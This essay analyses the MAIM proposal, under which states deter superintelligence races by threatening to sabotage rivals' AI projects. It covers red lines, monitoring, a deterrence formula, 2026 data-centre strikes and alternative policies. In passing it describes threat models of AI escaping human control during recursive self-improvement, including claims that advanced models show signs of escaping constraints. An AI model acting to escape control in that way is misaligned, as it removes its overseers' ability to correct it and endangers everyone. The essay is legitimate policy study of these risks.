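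The victim of a maiming attack may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would run that risk if it openly sabotaged an American project, and its leaders might prefer to take their chances with American superintelligence. Attacking in secret is safer for the saboteur, but an attack has to be open to work as a warning, and an open attack could start a war.

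MAIM also lacks strategic stability in the nuclear sense, because it works only if a state gains by striking first. Sabotage would come too late once the rival's project had succeeded. If two states both have advanced projects, each might gain by disabling the other's while its own was still running. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute such dangers to the race itself. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack early with or without MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the temptation. This argument supports their advice better than it supports the comparison with MAD.

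### Would a rival's superintelligence threaten a state's survival?

Sabotaging a nuclear power is so dangerous that a state would need a strong motive to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival could control it.

A rival that kept control of its AI could develop new weapons faster than anyone else. Some, such as better drones, might win conventional wars but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Others might end nuclear deterrence by revealing the position of every submarine and mobile launcher, or by stopping whatever missiles survived a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an American promise to use such power peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the rival lost control, the AI could endanger everyone, including countries that had never joined the race.

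Wildeford and Delaney doubt that controlled superintelligence would bring world domination. They describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of steady progress, with China only about six months behind the United States. They think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A country might also protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability after falling behind in AI.

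Hendrycks and colleagues answer the point about short leads with intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, running as 10,000 copies. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival when it starts such a recursion. By the time the rival reaches the same starting point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. This assumes that progress speeds up tenfold and doesn't stall, for example for lack of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

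Recursion is a weaker answer to the point about nuclear weapons. Five years of extra research might produce a design for a submarine detector, but the leader would still have to build and deploy thousands of them. It would also have to find nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, because a few surviving missiles may be enough to deter an attack. Still, the rival could fear being disarmed long before it was possible, since it could not check the limits of a superintelligence it did not own. The more it trusts its own arsenal, particularly its submarines, the less reason it has to risk a nuclear war over a data centre.

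Neither having nuclear weapons nor being only six months behind protects a state from an AI that has escaped control. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards would probably lead to loss of control. That danger should also restrain the state running the project, but they doubt it would do so enough. Officials who feared defeat more than disaster might accept a risk of 10% or more. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

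Chinese official writing now describes this danger in similar terms. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi repeated the warning on its website eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

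Wildeford and Delaney had worried that governments might not take AI seriously enough to act, and the essay is some evidence that China's might. But it supports only half of the motive, the fear of runaway AI. Qing Yuan does not discuss a rival that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, and does not threaten sabotage. The essay concludes that no country can manage these risks alone, urges states to stop treating AI as a weapon, and suggests that they start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. A public essay would be unlikely to reveal a plan to attack American data centres, so the absence of one is weak evidence that none exists. Even so, a government that fears runaway AI could prefer a treaty to sabotage.

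### Can sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not protect a superintelligence project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool it or to add many more chips later. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff would remain a danger afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

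Abecassis accepts that sabotage can do damage, but thinks it would only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. It would also be hard to reach enough of the hardware with physical attacks. Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that a state can rebuild data centres or move training to another site.

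Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises that simulate an AI race, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. He had never seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players can only discover what a game's designers or referees allow. The Stuxnet figure is thin evidence too, because it comes from one attack on a very different kind of machine. But *Superintelligence Strategy* gives no example of sabotage stopping a great power's project, either.

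A delay may be enough if the aim is only to prevent a monopoly. Sabotage that delays a leader by six months removes a six-month lead. If the leader then delays its rival by six months, the lead returns. Mutual sabotage may therefore slow both sides without changing who is ahead, which is roughly what happened in the exercises. A delay helps prevent loss of control only if people use the time to make AI safer or to reach an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for little more than such a delay. They hope MAIM can hold off the most dangerous development for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a delay alone would deter a government that believed its survival was at stake. He expects the threat would have to include punishment as well, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

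### Data centres under attack

In March 2026 Iran attacked data centres during its war with the United States and Israel. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. They knocked three Amazon Web Services sites offline, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Amazon said that drones hit both Emirati sites directly and that the Bahrain site was damaged by one that landed nearby (Fortune, *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026).

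Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because it might be supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

Some of the damage lasted. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bahrain operation was effectively offline in September, and that the company could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. By then cruise missiles had also hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Yet Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

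Iran has much less military power than the United States or China, yet it did damage that a very rich company could not repair in six months. That supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are hard to protect. Some customers carried on elsewhere, which supports Abecassis, but a project to build superintelligence might be much harder to move than a bank's systems because it would need an enormous number of spare chips. The strikes are also poor evidence about motive, because Iran was already at war and hit sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Attacking American or Chinese soil in peacetime would be a much more serious decision.

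The Emirati government responded by planning data centres that would be harder to destroy. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how the UAE quietly revised its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI project, one of the largest outside the United States. Stan (2026) writes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus. Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that the government is also considering building underground.

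The Emirates want their defences to protect them from Iran, not to let them build superintelligence. But Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to forgo defences of this kind, and a country that fears attack has an obvious reason to build them. Better protection against hackers and spies could be just as much of a problem for MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. States could then deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

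## Would the threat of sabotage hold back an AI race?

Even sabotage that only delays a project could prevent a race, if governments expected the sabotage and so decided not to start one. Abecassis, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions a deterrent threat must meet. Several concern the red line, the point past which the threatener has said or implied it will respond.

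1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatener can tell when someone crosses it.
3. The threatener can explain clearly where it is.
4. The target believes that the threatener is able to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes that the threatener is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the target stands to gain.
7. The target takes costs and benefits into account.

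### Drawing the line

Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is its red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at intelligence recursion. They write that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves. Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no margin, because AIs that write ordinary software can also help with AI research. A state could therefore move from permitted to forbidden use very quickly, and perhaps finish before anyone responded. He also expects "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

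In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. Both statements can be true, since he meant AI that helps to build its successors, while the proposed red line concerns AI that builds them alone. On the October figures, Google DeepMind was well short of that line. But if the 88% falls to 60%, then 20%, then 2%, a rival will have to decide which figure justifies an attack, and it may not be able to see the figures.

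States could instead set the line by what AI can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that rate of doubling, a government with six-month-old intelligence would underestimate the task length a rival's models can handle by a factor of about three. Abecassis adds that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that they keep improving models after training. A company could therefore cross such a line unintentionally.

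Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise line, since nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the country's power grid. But gradual automation inside a company isn't obvious in the way a blackout is. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too vague a threshold. They hope that regular talks would clarify the limits and that, if talks failed, early and mild sabotage would show that a state had crossed a line.

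A rival may misread such a message. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One exercise proves little, but an escalation ladder depends on the other side understanding each rung.

### Spotting a violation

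In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to monitoring a rival's AI progress. A state can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, built for much less money than American companies spent on theirs. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow. Frontier development is scattered across at least a dozen American laboratories, some of which work at several sites. Finally, spying on a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its models, so monitoring could itself raise tensions.

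A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing ahead, and sabotage what was going to be a nationwide cloud service. In another, they miss a powerful new model architecture and do nothing until China has superintelligence.

Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 out of 1,000 suspicious projects are secret attempts at recursion, and that analysts flag 90% of these but also 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If they demanded stronger evidence, they might flag only 1% of the harmless projects but half of the dangerous ones. Most alarms would then be real, but 25 attempts would go unnoticed. A state that thinks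 a single missed attempt could end its independence will prefer false alarms. That weakens assurance, because a rival that keeps to the rules may be sabotaged anyway. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja's remedy is inspections, which they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade reluctant states to accept.

Abecassis finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, yet it needs the threat to get the inspections that would reveal them. To get around this, it would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until its rival accepted inspections. That would be compellence, which Schelling expected to be harder than deterrence. States sometimes accept inspections in arms-control agreements when both sides benefit, but that is a reason to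 offer a bargain as well as a threat.

### Believing the threat

It is doubtful that sabotage could stop a great power's AI project. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate by one of MAIM's earlier critics, adds that China doesn't seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. Washington might therefore mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

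Threats of cyberattack are more credible, because states already carry out such attacks. But cyberattacks probably do less lasting damage, so the threatener has to choose between a credible threat and a severe one. Escalating step by step could help. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" without much consequence, and that a series of real attacks would be more convincing than another warning. But if the threatener had to carry out those attacks, deterrence would already have failed at least once.

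Governments also regard building data centres as normal and bombing them as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject RAND researchers' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they think the description better fits a bid for total dominance. They may be right about who would be to blame, but a government deciding whether to race will care more about whether its rival would really attack.

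### Why a state might race anyway

In their RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also question what the threat of sabotage would achieve. A state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

The basic formula for deterrence can show how much this matters. Let *B* be the value of winning the race, *K* the cost of trying and *q* the chance of success once rivals are using sabotage. Holding back is also risky here. Let *r* be the chance that a rival wins if the state holds back, and *L* the loss that this would bring. If the state races and fails, it faces the same risk as if it had never tried, so only success removes the danger. Let *P* be any extra punishment that the rival inflicts when sabotage succeeds. If sabotage is the only cause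 of failure, the state will race when

*q*(*B* + *rL*) > *K* + (1 − *q*)*P*

Suppose *B* is 100, *r* is 50% and *L* is 100. Fear of losing to the rival raises the value of success from 100 to 150. If trying costs 10 and sabotage cuts the chance of success to 20%, the state still races because its expected gain of 30 exceeds the cost. To stop it by denial alone, sabotage would have to push the chance of success below about 7%. Without the fear of losing, the threshold would be 10%.

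A punishment of 50 reverses the decision. Sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, so the punishment adds an expected loss of 40. This brings the total expected loss from racing to 50, which exceeds the expected gain of 30. But this punishment has to come on top of losing the project, perhaps through attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and such attacks are more likely to lead to war.

The figures are invented, and the formula is simplified. It assumes that racing doesn't change the rival's chance of winning, that success brings no risk of losing control of the AI, and that leaders care only about average outcomes. Abecassis notes that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that looked good on average, while frightened leaders might take one that looked bad.

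Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can help even against a state determined to race, because protecting the project would take resources away from research. In the formula, protection raises *K*, but it also raises *q*. Suppose the state spends another 15 on protection and doubles its chance of success to 40%. Racing is now worth 60 and costs 55, including the punishment, so the state races again. This is why MAIM depends heavily on states leaving their data centres exposed.

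The argument for threatening sabotage is stronger if the threat is tied to the most dangerous methods, such as recursion. A state that gave up recursion could continue with slower research, so it would lose much less than one that gave up the race. It might also judge the slower route less likely to end in a loss of control.

Deterrence is also more likely to work against a state that races mainly out of fear. Suppose it values winning at only 20, apart from preventing a rival's victory. If the rival has a 50% chance of winning, success is worth 70, and a 20% chance of success gives the state an expected gain of 14 at a cost of 10. If sabotage also cuts the rival's chance to 20%, success is worth only 40. The expected gain falls to 8, which is less than the cost, so the state holds back. A state that valued winning at 100 would still race.

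How much anyone would gain from winning an AI race is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analyses how an AI lead might produce economic, social or military benefits, and treats none of them as guaranteed. If governments came to doubt these benefits, both racing and sabotage would look less attractive. But a state that believes superintelligence would bring domination has a reason to race as well as to sabotage its rival, which is a difficulty for MAIM.

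Leaders may not make such a calculation. Private companies do most AI development, and a government may let them continue because it fears that interfering would ruin its chance of winning. Abecassis also doubts that either the United States or China would accept being inferior. If both would rather fight, the situation resembles Zagare's case in which a believable threat fails because the challenger dislikes the status quo too much. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that national security officials on both sides will understand the danger, and that no state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected a strong response.

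### Delaney's estimate

Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the likely saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it launches them, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three will happen.

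These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes in them affect the result considerably. Adding ten percentage points to each raises it to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. A reader commenting on the essay chose 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%, but the 95% includes mild cyberattacks that might not cause a six-month delay. Another commenter doubted that Chinese leaders would ever be sure enough of the danger to risk a war over it.

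The estimate also measures something slightly different from deterrence. Delaney's second step requires China to attack, whereas a perfect deterrent would keep the United States from racing, so China would never have to attack. He writes that a government expecting sabotage might decide not to race, or might race in secret. A secret race would be the worse outcome, since it would make each side's monitoring less reliable.

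### Alternatives

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers sabotage as an American option in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wants the United States to prepare responses, up to bombing Chinese data centres, in case China gets close to AGI first (Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war (Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*).

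A think tank's advice isn't government policy, but it gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that norms will change. It is less encouraging as a plan for deterrence, because it uses AGI as the threshold, which they consider too vague, and because preparations for American strikes would restrain only China.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others, so that neither country suddenly becomes able to dominate the other. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines those promises with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and stronger protection against attacks and accidents. It includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, the opposite of what MAIM requires. Mazarr compares this to the secure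 second-strike forces that he credits with keeping the nuclear peace.

The choice between Mazarr's plan and MAIM depends mostly on how fast AI advances. If progress is gradual, threatening to bomb data centres adds danger for little benefit. If AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a large one within months, hardened data centres would leave a rival with few ways to stop the leader short of war. Mazarr concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change governments' behaviour, and that promises alone won't create enough trust.

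Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Under their plan, another from RAND, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The plan is not meant to win the race or slow it. It uses deterrence by denial to discourage attacks, whereas MAIM uses it to discourage the building of superintelligence. The plan could make war less likely, but it would not give researchers more time to make AI safe.

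Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. States could watch these more easily than they could judge a model's abilities, but the earlier line would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, and think inspections would make them possible. Arnold's warning that chips are an unreliable guide to progress matters less here, because inspectors would only have to check whether a state had more computing power than the rules allowed.

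Such a limit might also come from a treaty. The law professors Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country, and in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In the formula, a treaty that works lowers *r*, the chance that a rival wins while the state holds back. That weakens the motive to race, whereas threats only increase what a state stands to lose by racing.

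Any limit on computing power will weaken with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that once a company has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and algorithms improve. If the computing cost fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. States would have to keep tightening the limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller data centres.
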